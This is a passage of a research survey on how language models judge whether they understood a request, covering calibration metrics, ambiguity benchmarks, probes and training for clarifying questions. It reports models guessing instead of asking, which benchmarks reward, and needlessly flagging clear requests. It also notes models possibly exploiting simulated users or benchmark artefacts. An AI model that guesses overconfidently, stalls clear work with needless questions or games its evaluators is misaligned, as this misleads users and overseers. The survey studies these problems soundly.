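Suppose a model reads ten requests. It is 90 per cent confident about five of them and understands four of those. It is 60 per cent confident about the other five and understands two. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over all groups b

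Here N is the number of requests and n_b is the number in group b. The gap is 10 points in the first group and 20 in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.15. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right from wrong. It is the probability that the model was more confident about a randomly chosen request it understood than about a randomly chosen one it misread, counting ties as half. The example has six understood requests and four misread ones, which makes 24 pairs. The model was more confident about the understood request in 12 pairs, equally confident in 10 and less confident in 2, giving an AUROC of (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. Guessing at random gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

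A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If this one had been 60 per cent confident about all ten requests, its ECE would be 0 but its AUROC only 0.5. If it had said 30 per cent instead of 90 and 10 instead of 60, its ECE would rise to 0.40, but its AUROC would still be 0.71. A developer could correct the second case by converting 30 per cent to 80 and 10 per cent to 40, but no conversion would raise the AUROC in the first case, because every request has the same number.

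To calculate either score for confidence in the reading, researchers have to know what each user meant, and they rarely do. Most studies instead use questions that people have labelled ambiguous or clear, and test whether a model can tell the two apart.

### Asking the model to judge

The most common source of such labels is AmbigQA, a dataset based on questions that people typed into Google. Annotators marked the questions that had more than one reading and wrote a separate version for each reading. For example, one version of "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" was "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?"

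In *Knowing but Not Showing*, published in May 2026, Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, of which 575 were ambiguous and 425 clear. They also used the 2,460 rewritten versions of the ambiguous questions. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and all have successors. It is unclear which versions the two Claude models were, because the text names Claude 3.5 but one appendix table lists Claude 4.5.

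In the experiment, the models first answered the questions, with and without passages retrieved from Wikipedia. They then judged whether each question was ambiguous. Finally, another model, GPT-5 nano, classified each of their responses to the questions as an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions without retrieved text, seven of the ten models gave an answer more than 95 per cent of the time, and the other three 86 to 93 per cent. On average, the models asked for clarification on about 1.2 per cent of ambiguous questions, and on 0.4 per cent when they had the Wikipedia passages. Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing" and blame training that rewards answers people rate as helpful.

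Part of this gap comes from the instructions. In the first part, the models were told to answer the question directly, so it isn't surprising that few of them asked anything. However, the 2026 models tested in VagueBench were given no such instruction and rarely asked either. GPT-5 nano's labels are also somewhat unreliable. It labelled 99.5 per cent of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3 per cent as containing a question and none as containing a refusal, yet it classed only 91.7 per cent as answers and nothing else.

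### Recognition or habit?

A model that labels every question ambiguous will catch all the ambiguous ones, even if it cannot tell them from clear ones. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging a model's accuracy on ambiguous questions and its accuracy on clear ones. A model that always gives the same label, or labels questions at random, scores 50 per cent. The table gives balanced accuracy percentages calculated from Su and Cardie's results. Only the last column shows results for models given the retrieved text.

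| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 54.6 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 52.4 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 55.6 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 59.9 | 62.2 |
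| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 67.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 53.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 50.8 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 52.4 | 56.1 |

On average, the models called 62 per cent of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 49 per cent of the clear ones. Only the difference of about 12 points is evidence that they recognised ambiguity, and the rest looks like a tendency to say "ambiguous" when asked. GPT-4 had the opposite tendency and called nearly everything clear. The average balanced accuracy was 56 per cent, when guessing would give 50. Most of these models recognised little of the ambiguity and showed almost none of what they recognised, so "knowing but not showing" is too generous a description of them.

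The models called 47 per cent of the rewritten questions ambiguous, even though annotators had written each one to have a single reading. GPT-4o called 65 per cent of them ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B asked for clarification more than the other models did, and they asked slightly more often when a question was clear than when it was ambiguous.

Retrieved text raised balanced accuracy for nine of the ten models, to an average of 60 per cent, mainly because they called fewer clear questions ambiguous. It therefore made them slightly better at telling clear questions from ambiguous ones, but even less likely to ask for clarification.

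The models may be somewhat better than these scores suggest, because some of AmbigQA's labels are wrong. Tang and colleagues found that the dataset treats "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" as ambiguous because annotators had added different years to it. Lee, Park and colleagues (*Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, 2026) relabelled 206 supposedly ambiguous questions as clear. For one of these, about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine, the "conflicting" answers were a peak, a state and a country that all described the same place. But label errors could explain why models flagged 47 per cent of the rewritten questions only if nearly half of those questions were still ambiguous.

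Models show the same habit with programming requests. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) pairs clear tasks with ambiguous versions of them, so a model that flagged every task as ambiguous would be right about half the time. Claude 3.5 flagged 97 per cent of the tasks with an ambiguous word, but only 51 per cent of its warnings were right, so it must also have flagged about 94 per cent of the clear versions. On another set, where the sentence structure was ambiguous, it flagged 98 per cent of the tasks. In three quarters of those it couldn't say which part was ambiguous, so a user would have learned little from the warning.

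Newer models seem good at finding some kinds of ambiguity once they know it is there. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) planted three ambiguities in each of a set of business tasks and told GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 to find exactly three. All four were nearly perfect at spotting inconsistent facts and loosely defined terms, but their results on other types varied widely. The test can't show whether they would have reported ambiguities in a clear task.

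Even a model that always answers "yes" could give "yes" a higher probability when a question is ambiguous, so that probability might reveal more than the answer itself. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* with Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B. On AmbigQA questions with a Wikipedia passage attached, these small models' probabilities distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones hardly better than chance (AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55).

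### Simulating what the user might mean

When answers vary from run to run, the model may be switching between readings, or it may simply not know the answer. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, try to separate the two by looking at the variety of readings instead of the variety of answers. Their method, Intent-Sim, first has the model write a clarifying question. The model then plays the user and answers that question ten times. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing, and the spread across groups is the entropy:

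H = −Σ p × log₂ p, summed over all groups

Here p is the share of replies in a group. For the question "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations. The simulated user meant awards won in 80 per cent of replies and nominations in 20 per cent, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. When the request was to translate "There, on the trunk" into French, 60 per cent of replies took "trunk" to mean the back of a car and 40 per cent a storage chest, which gives 0.97 bits. If all ten replies had meant the same thing, the entropy would be 0, and the assistant would have no reason to ask.

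Zhang and Choi tested whether high entropy picks out questions on which the model would do better after hearing what the user meant, rather than questions that are ambiguous. Whether clarification would help is closer to what an assistant needs to know, since many ambiguous requests have one obvious reading.

Intent-Sim had the highest AUROC in four of six combinations of model and task, but the scores were low. On AmbigQA it reached 0.63 with GPT-3, 0.57 with the larger Llama 2 model and 0.50, no better than chance, with the smaller one. When GPT-3 got clarification on only the 30 per cent of questions with the highest entropy, it improved 49 per cent as much as it would have with clarification on all of them. Choosing questions at random would have given 30 per cent. Measuring the spread of GPT-3's answers, without simulating any users, also gave 49 per cent, so the simulation added little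 on this task.

Lee and colleagues reject the spread of answers as a measure of ambiguity. "Where is the Colosseum?" can be answered with Rome, Italy or Europe, which are all correct, while "What is the capital of Georgia?" can be answered with Tbilisi or Atlanta, which can't both be. They count a question as ambiguous only if two of its valid answers can't both be true under one reading. Their system has a model generate candidate answers, checks each pair for contradictions, and uses a trained classifier to decide. It outperformed the methods based on spread, some of which labelled almost every question ambiguous, though it had the advantage of training on labels that follow its own definition. The definition also suits factual questions better than other requests, since two drafts of a Valentine's card don't contradict each other even though the user may want only one.

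Chen and colleagues describe a different problem, which affects methods that have a model rephrase a question before answering it. When rephrasing "When did the team win the championship?", a model may name a specific team, which removes the ambiguity before it can be measured. They instead make small mechanical changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym or "who" with "which person", and check whether the answers change. This usually worked better than the alternatives, but on AmbigQA its AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.63.

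### Looking inside the model

Probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations, score much higher. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes distinguished ambiguous AmbigQA questions from clear ones with 91 to 95 per cent accuracy, and probes that used only one to three neurons did nearly as well. When the researchers changed the activity of three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the model declined or asked for clarification on 52 per cent of the ambiguous questions it had previously answered.

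If these probes detect ambiguity, models contain far more information about it than their answers show. But the clear questions in this test were made by rewriting the ambiguous ones to add details such as "NBA". A probe could score well by detecting those details, or the extra length, even if the model had not represented a second reading. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends checking for this by training another classifier only on features of the text, such as its length and keywords. A probe's score is evidence of something inside the model only to the extent that it beats this classifier's score. Most studies of probes don't include this check.

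Zhang, Duan and colleagues tested their smaller probes on 1,000 quiz questions in their original wording, and the probes correctly classified 89 to 99 per cent of them as clear. This is some evidence against the simpler explanation, but quiz questions also tend to be long and detailed. The signal also appeared within the model's first few layers, where one would expect to find simple features of the text. Changing the neurons shows that they affect whether the model answers, but they could do so without representing ambiguity. A better test would use short, clear questions and long, ambiguous ones.

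### Readings that never occur to the model

Models may do badly on these tests partly because passing requires them to know every reading, including both Jungle Book films. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues argued that ambiguity should instead depend on the model. They call a question ambiguous for a model only if the model can produce at least two correct answers to it.

Their method for finding those answers, CircleClar, has three steps. First, the model lists every answer that could be correct, and it does this six times. For each answer, it then writes a more specific question that should have only that answer, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" for Sterling Holloway. Finally, it answers the new question ten times. The method keeps an answer if it comes up at least six times and more often than any other. If no answer is kept, the assistant should decline. If one is kept,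 it should give that answer, and if several are, it should ask for clarification.

Tang and colleagues tested CircleClar on four models, including GPT-5.5, using AmbigQA and 100 questions whose labels they had checked by hand. It was the best method overall at detecting ambiguity as they define it, while most of the others, including Intent-Sim, were close to chance. However, they used a similar repeated-answer test to decide which answers each model knew, which may have favoured CircleClar. CircleClar helped the smaller models most. On the checked questions, GPT-5.5 found the right set of answers about as well by listing them once as it did with CircleClar.

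CircleClar also chose between answering, asking and declining better than most of the alternatives. One alternative, from *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026), shows a model a sample of its own answers before it decides what to do. In most of the tests by Tang and colleagues, this method did little better than always making the same choice. Apparently, a model can be shown that its answers differ and still not ask when it should.

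Lee and colleagues consider it a weakness to define ambiguity by what one model knows, because a question's label then changes whenever the model does. The definition also doesn't penalize a model for gaps in its knowledge. By this standard, a model that knows only the 2016 film is right to answer "Scarlett Johansson", even if the user meant the 1967 one. If a new version of a model lost its knowledge of the older film, it would have one fewer clarifying question to ask and could score just as well. The definition is useful for deciding what a given model could have noticed, but to measure how often users get the wrong answer, researchers also need to count the readings the model doesn't know.

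A model can't be unsure between two readings if it generates only one. If it simulates ten users who all mean the 2016 film, the entropy is 0, the same as for a clear question, and under a rule that weighs the downsides of each option, it will answer. Sampling more answers helps only if the missing reading has some chance of coming up.

A model can also miss a reading even when it knows about both films. GPT-5.5 could often give an answer when the question spelled out the reading, even though it had not produced that answer from the original wording. On the checked questions, fifty sampled answers covered on average only 58 per cent of the answers it could reliably give when the reading was spelled out. A single request to list all the possible answers covered 69 per cent. Developers can therefore learn somewhat more by asking a model what else a request could mean than by asking whether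 it is sure.

Missing information is probably harder to notice than ambiguity. Huang, Zhang and colleagues, who tested models on logic problems with facts removed, argue that an ambiguous request at least contains its competing readings. When a fact is missing, nothing in the wording points to the gap, and the model can fill it with a typical value without noticing. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) offers some support from an experiment with invented words. It reports that a model's activations changed when the context settled which of two unrelated meanings a word had, but not when the context made a broad word more specific. The narrower meanings may have been too close to the broad one for a difference to show. But if models can leave a broad word unspecified and carry on, an assistant could plan a whole "family holiday" with no internal sign that the children's ages were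 missing.

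## Can a model be trained to judge its own understanding?

Models may judge their own understanding poorly because ordinary training does little to reward doing it well. Developers usually collect several replies to the same message, have people pick the best one, and adjust the model to produce more replies like it. Suppose a rater sees the question "When did The Office end?" and must choose between "2013" and "Do you mean the British or the American series?" The second reply looks like a delay next to a finished answer. But the rater never sees the rest of the conversation, where asking might have led to the right date and answering "2013" might have misled the user. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models so seldom ask clarifying questions.

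Tests also push models to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students sitting an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 20 per cent sure of an answer gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by leaving a blank, so guessing is always the better choice. A model that asks for clarification also scores nothing. Of the ten popular tests examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the ones that guess.

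Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model how sure it has to be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 80 per cent sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1). They want to add this scoring to existing tests, because a few new tests that reward honesty would have little influence beside the many that reward guessing.

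This would do less for misunderstood requests. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Their theory defines errors only by the words of the prompt, so this answer doesn't count as one. A clarifying question would still score 0, the same as "I don't know", even though it could lead to a right answer in a real conversation. To reward the question fairly, a test has to supply the user's reply and mark what the model does next.

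### Prompting a model to check first

In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) built a similar test and a method that needed no training. They made an ambiguous copy of each of 200 trivia questions, so that "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" They gave the model a few questions labelled as ambiguous or clear, then measured the probability it assigned to the label "ambiguous" for a new question. If the probability was high enough, they prompted the model to write a clarifying question. A second model, which could see the unambiguous original, replied as the user, and the first model then answered.

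Kuhn and colleagues cut the mark for a right answer by 20% if the model had asked for clarification of a clear question. With this penalty, text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, scored 34.3 when it answered as usual, 37.5 when its instructions told it to ask about ambiguous questions, 48.3 when it always asked, and 54.4 with CLAM. Without the penalty, always asking scored 53.5 and CLAM 54.8, so most of CLAM's lead came from not asking about clear questions. Judging by how its score changed with the size of the penalty, CLAM asked needlessly about roughly one in fifteen of the clear questions it got right.

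These questions were easy to sort, though, because "she" is obviously unclear when the question names nobody, and because the labelled examples came from the same set as the questions. Kuhn and colleagues preferred their own questions to AmbigQA's partly because AmbigQA's ambiguity is often subtle. Much newer models still failed to recognise that kind of ambiguity.

### Judging a question by what follows

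Annotators could judge a clarifying question better if they saw the next exchange. Zhang, Knox and Choi propose that annotators answer each clarifying question, read the model's final answer, and only then choose between the model's original replies. In their experiments, simulated users took the annotators' place. If a request had three acceptable answers, three simulated users each expected a different one. If asking gave all three the answer they expected and a direct answer satisfied only one, the clarifying question was preferred. Ties went to the direct answer, so that the model wouldn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

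They trained small versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma on such preferences and tested them on 1,960 AmbigQA questions. The table shows F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and combine the share of expected answers a model found with the share of its answers that were right.

| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
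| Always ask, trained on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, trained on the final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Choose whether to ask, trained on the final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The ratings in the third row came from a model trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. Training on these ratings helped two of the models and slightly harmed the third, while training on the final answers helped all three by 5 to 7 points. Preferences between single replies are evidently a poor guide to which questions are useful. This comparison doesn't test Zhang, Knox and Choi's suspicion that raters also prefer answers over questions.

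Asking first helped Llama 2 even on clear questions, where it scored 38.3, compared with 25.4 when it answered directly. One possible reason is that the simulated user knew the right answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but other replies could still hint at it, and a real user who didn't know the answer couldn't give such hints.

### Rewards for drawing out information

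Reinforcement learning is a more direct way to teach a model to ask questions. It rewards the model for certain actions, making it more likely to repeat them. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to professional writing tasks from 25 fields. The model saw the aim of each task and the relevant facts, but not the procedure or the required format. It could ask up to five questions, and earned a point for each one that a simulated user had to use the hidden information to answer. GPT-4o then wrote the document.

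This training raised the small model Qwen2.5-7B's score on a checklist of what the document should contain from 0.50 to 0.65. Training it instead to imitate synthetic conversations lowered the score to 0.46. Three people compared the higher-scoring version's questions with those of OpenAI's o3-mini on 30 tasks. They preferred the trained model's questions 62 per cent of the time and o3-mini's 20 per cent.

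But every task had hidden information and the model wasn't penalised for asking questions, so it had no reason to learn when not to ask. It may also have learned to ask users for things they wanted it to provide. For example, it asked a teacher planning maths lessons how to structure plans that build on existing knowledge while using varied teaching methods. The judges were told to favour questions that would inspire a brainstorming session, and this one might, but a teacher who asks for a lesson plan could fairly expect the assistant to work that out.

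Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentRL*, added penalties for bad questions. Their model asks the user questions before a research agent starts on a report. The agent may work for half an hour, so a misunderstanding wastes much more time than it would in a chat. They took 50 research tasks, removed explicit requirements from each, and added unstated preferences that they inferred from the criteria for grading the reports. They arranged questions about these requirements and preferences in a graph, because some questions make sense only after the user has answered others. Following different paths through the graph produced 2,347 exchanges for training.

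In the first stage, the model received a higher reward the closer its question was in meaning to one the graph called for at that point, and a lower reward if it packed several questions into one. The second stage added conversations with a simulated user and penalties for repetition and for asking about things the user didn't care about.

The trained model, again Qwen2.5-7B, scored the same on prepared dialogues with or without the penalties. In live conversations with the simulated user, 36 per cent of its questions matched something the user wanted when it had been trained with the penalties, compared with 13 per cent without them. Scoring single questions in prepared dialogues can therefore miss a model's tendency to repeat itself or wander off the subject.

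The interviews improved the reports more on one benchmark than on the other. The score for Qwen's research agent rose from 39.4 to 43.7 on new tasks from the benchmark that had supplied the training tasks, and from 53.4 to 55.2 on another benchmark. Luo and colleagues fixed the interview at nine questions because reports improved up to nine and got worse with twelve, so the model learned what to ask but never had to decide whether to ask.

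### How DialogGRPO works

Zhang and colleagues built VagueBench by removing details from real requests, and they also used such requests to train models. Their method, DialogGRPO, works out the possible conversations in advance, so no simulated user has to run during training.

The method begins with a graph in which each point is a set of facts the assistant knows. For the user who typed "Palo Alto Japanese food", the starting point contains only the city and the cuisine. GLM-5.1, a strong model that can see the complete request, proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers each one. A question about the occasion and the budget leads to a point that also contains the business dinner and the limit of $120 per person. A question about allergies might get the answer "no particular preference". That question leads to no new point, but it stays in the data as a bad example.

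Asking about the budget and then the occasion gives the assistant the same facts as asking in the opposite order, so the method merges the two paths and explores what follows only once. A path ends when no facts are missing, when another model judges that the assistant knows enough, or when the path reaches a maximum length.

The method then gives each question a reward:

reward = expected final score + α × number of new facts

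New facts count only up to a limit, and α sets the weight of each one. The method estimates the final score by sampling several paths that could follow the question. It scores each path by how well the final answer covers what the user wanted, minus a small penalty for each question asked. A question that reveals nothing gets the average expected score of its alternatives, minus the penalty for one question.

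Both parts of the reward help. When Zhang and colleagues removed the expected final score from the reward, coverage on the vaguest requests fell from 0.67 to 0.60, apparently because the model chose questions that revealed a lot at once but led to worse answers. When they instead removed the reward for new facts, coverage fell only to 0.66, but each question drew out slightly less information.

Finally, the method compares the questions that start from the same point:

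advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose three questions have rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.16, so their advantages are about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. The model learns to imitate all three, but training weights each by e^(advantage/β), so a smaller β gives the best questions relatively more weight. With β at 1, the best question gets about 3.4 times the weight of the middle one, and the worst gets about 0.3 times.

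After this training, Qwen3.5-27B asked for clarification on 88.4 per cent of requests whose goal was obscured, 91.2 per cent of those that had also lost most of their details, and 5.2 per cent of complete ones. Before training, it had asked on at most 2 per cent of each kind. Most of the change didn't require the comparisons, since a version that only imitated the paths with the highest rewards asked on 82.0, 85.6 and 6.4 per cent, respectively.

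Zhang and colleagues think the model learned not to ask needless questions because any question about a nearly complete request gains little and so gets a low advantage. This can't be the whole explanation, because an advantage only compares a question with its alternatives. If all the questions are equally useless, each has an advantage of 0, and training would still teach the model to imitate them. The model probably learned to stop asking from examples in which it answers once it has enough information.

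Not all of the improvement in the answers came from asking questions. On complete requests, where the trained model hardly asked anything, coverage rose from 0.58 to 0.74. It rose by about the same amount, from 0.49 to 0.64, on requests that had kept their details, so questions may have contributed little there. Coverage rose almost twice as much on the vaguest requests, from 0.38 to 0.67, and questions probably account for much of the extra gain.

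### Comparing asking with carrying on

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to value a question by how much it improves the result rather than how much it reveals. For example, an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline should ask when the user has to arrive, not which airline they prefer.

During training, CLEAT continues a conversation several times from the same point. In some continuations the agent asks a particular question. In the others it chooses what to do next, which may include asking a question of its own. The value of the particular question is the average result when the agent is made to ask it minus the average result when the agent chooses. For example, if the agent books a suitable flight in four of five continuations after asking about the deadline, and in three of five otherwise, the question has a value of 0.2.

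This differs from the value of information, which assumes that the assistant makes the best possible use of every reply. In CLEAT, a question has zero value if the agent ignores the reply and negative value if the agent misuses it.

A second, smaller model learns to predict this value from the conversation alone. The agent then asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero. The agent learns from the same continuations. As it improves, a question may become more useful because the agent handles replies better, or less useful because the agent no longer needs the reply. The predictions therefore have to be updated as the agent changes. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating them early in training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

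With the small model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT raised the success rate on a set of travel tasks from 26.7 to 63.7 per cent, while the best competing method reached 50.5. CLEAT had the highest average in all ten of the researchers' tests, though sometimes only slightly, as with 24.9 against 24.2 per cent on telecoms support. The older CLAM method did well on travel, at 46.2 per cent, but cut the success rate on another task from 49.1 to 20.3, so detecting ambiguity evidently doesn't guarantee that asking a question will help.

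The agent itself had also improved, and still succeeded on 59.5 per cent of the travel tasks without the second model's guidance. However, Huang and colleagues gave it a fixed list of things it could ask about. Their method also has to replay the same conversation with the same user many times, which is hard to do outside a simulation.

### Training confidence in the reading

A model trained to decide when to ask for clarification learns to ask as often as the stakes in training warranted. If a company later uses the model for bank transfers instead of restaurant recommendations, it should ask more often, but it won't adjust by itself. A calibrated probability that it has understood the request would be more useful, because the developer could weigh that probability against the harm a mistake would do in the new setting.

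Forecasters have a way of encouraging honest probabilities, called a scoring rule. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Suppose a model believes there is a 0.7 chance that the user means the American version of The Office. If it reports r, its expected squared error is

0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r²

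Reporting 0.7 gives 0.21. Reporting 1.0 gives 0.30, and reporting 0.5 gives 0.25, so the model does best by stating its true belief.

The Brier score also rewards a model for assigning higher confidence to requests it is more likely to get right. A model that assigns 70 per cent confidence to every request, and is right 70 per cent of the time, has an average error of 0.21. Suppose another model assigns 95 per cent to half the requests and 45 per cent to the rest, and is right at those rates. It is also right 70 per cent of the time overall, but its average error is about 0.15.

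*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses the Brier score to train a model's confidence in its answers. The model reasons about a question, then gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. The reward combines a point for a right answer with the Brier score for that probability. Rewarding only right answers often made models' confidence less reliable, but the combined reward improved both accuracy and calibration.

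The same approach could train a model's confidence in its reading of a request. This is a proposal, and success with answers doesn't show that it would work. Researchers would take requests whose full meaning they know and remove some details. The model would state the most likely reading and its confidence, then find out what the user meant. It would get 1 point if the reading was right, minus the squared error of its confidence. Without the point for a right reading, a model could get a perfect score by choosing an absurd reading and giving it a probability of 0. With both parts, the model does best by choosing the most likely reading and reporting its true belief, which gives an expected score of p − p(1 − p), or p², for a reading with probability p.

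This kind of training might even help with interpretations the model never considers. A model that knows only the 2016 Jungle Book film would lose points whenever a simulated user meant the 1967 one. It could learn to be less sure about films that have been remade, even if it couldn't name the other version. But its confidence would be calibrated only for users like those in training. If 70 per cent of the simulated users meant the American version of The Office and most real users are British, the model will be too confident that they mean the American one.

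### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can also announce rewards in a prompt without training the model. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 1, and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. They also asked for a confidence figure and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. When a model declined to answer, they made it guess anyway to see whether it would have been wrong.

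The I-CALM paper tested its prompt on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure facts. With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97 per cent of the questions and got 53 per cent of those wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56 per cent and got 36 per cent of those wrong. It withheld 64 per cent of the answers that would have been wrong, but also 19 per cent of those that would have been right.

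With these payoffs, a model should answer only if it is more than 70 per cent sure, because p − (1 − p), where p is its chance of being right, is greater than 0.4 only when p is above 0.7. If its confidence were calibrated, more than 70 per cent of its answers would be right. The actual share of right answers was 64.5 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 67.8 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 48.5 for Llama 3 8B.

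GPT-5 mini also didn't weigh the payoffs very carefully. In a separate comparison, its share of wrong answers stayed at about 42 per cent when the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 point to 100, although at the higher penalty it should have answered only when it was more than 99 per cent sure. Similarly, Berant and colleagues found that an untrained model made poor use of penalties stated in its prompt. Rewards seem to work better when they are part of training than when they are only described to the model.

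Zong and colleagues used only questions with a verifiable answer and excluded underspecified ones. A reward for "I don't know" might also discourage guessing at unclear requests. But training would not encourage the model to ask which version of The Office the user meant unless a clarifying question earned a higher reward than "I don't know."

### Better judgement or just more questions?

A higher ask rate is evidence of better judgement only if the model still answers clear requests of the same kind without asking. On VagueBench, asking about nine in ten vague requests but only one in twenty complete ones looks like good judgement. The results on AmbigQA, which Zhang and colleagues did not use in training, are less convincing. DialogGRPO raised the share of ambiguous questions that the models asked about from 1.1 per cent to 16.3 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B and 34.4 per cent for Gemma3-27B.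 Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the skill carries over to new data. But their scores imply that only about 68 per cent of Qwen's clarifying questions, and 64 per cent of Gemma's, concerned ambiguous questions. About 60 per cent of the AmbigQA questions that Zhang, Knox and Choi used were ambiguous. If the proportion was similar here, choosing at random which questions to ask about would have done nearly as well, and Gemma sought clarification on roughly 29 per cent of the clear questions.

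The models may have partly learned to recognise VagueBench's editing, since the same procedure removed details from the training and test requests and may have left similar traces in both. On MultiWOZ, a test in which an assistant collects the details it needs for a task, training raised Qwen's success rate from 11.4 to 24.7 per cent. Gemma, which had asked twice as often on AmbigQA, improved only from 15.1 to 17.8 per cent.

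Zhang, Knox and Choi's Llama 2 model was hardly better than chance at recognising ambiguity. Its choices about whether to ask a clarifying question matched the human labels 53.7 per cent of the time. Choosing at random with the same ask rate would have matched 52.1 per cent, and always asking would have matched about 60 per cent. However, the model was noticeably better than chance at recognising clear questions that it could answer correctly. The researchers argue that it had learned when asking would be useful rather than when a request is ambiguous. For example, if a user asks who is in The Jungle Book and the model doesn't know the cast of either film, asking which one they mean won't help. In support of this argument, a separate classifier matched the labels more often, at 59.0 per cent, but led to slightly worse answers.

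The best evidence of improved judgement comes from CLEAT. On IN3, which mixes vague instructions with complete ones, Qwen3-4B chose correctly between asking and proceeding 65.7 per cent of the time before training and 84.0 per cent afterwards. The best competing method reached 77.5 per cent. The trained agent was still better at recognising that something was missing than at finding out everything that was missing. On another set of tasks with missing information, it gave a correct final answer 48.4 per cent of the time but cleared up every missing point in only 34.9 per cent of cases.

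All of these methods used simulated users in training or testing, and these can be unrealistic in ways that a model may exploit. GLM-5.1 wrote the candidate questions for DialogGRPO's training and also played the user in the VagueBench test, so the trained model may have learned to ask questions that GLM-5.1 answers well. Simulated users also make mistakes. The one in CLAM gave the right clarification 99 per cent of the time on trivia questions, but only 68 per cent of the time when a name could refer to two things, because its reply sometimes fitted both.

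A model trained with simulated users can still help real ones, as M R and colleagues' image assistant did when 76 people tried it. But few researchers have checked whether their models do. In Huang, Chen and colleagues' study, the judges who preferred the trained model read its questions and the resulting outlines but didn't answer any questions themselves.

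## Testing in languages the model knows poorly

A Swahili speaker who asks for an alarm at "saa mbili asubuhi" wants it to ring at 8 am. The words mean "hour two of the morning", but Swahili speakers count the hours from about sunrise. A model that translates word by word will set the alarm for 2 am, and nothing in the sentence is odd enough to prompt a clarifying question.

Models make more of these mistakes in languages they know poorly. If they don't also become less confident, they guess when they should ask. Asking may not help either, since they may also misread the reply.

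### Confidence outside English

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the confidence of small open models from eight families. One of its tests was MMMLU, an English multiple-choice exam that professionals translated into 14 other languages. The table shows the results for Llama 3, which its developers tuned mainly in English, and Aya, which was built for many languages.

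| Model and languages | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, English | 61.2 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3, high-resource | 46.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3, low-resource | 36.3 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
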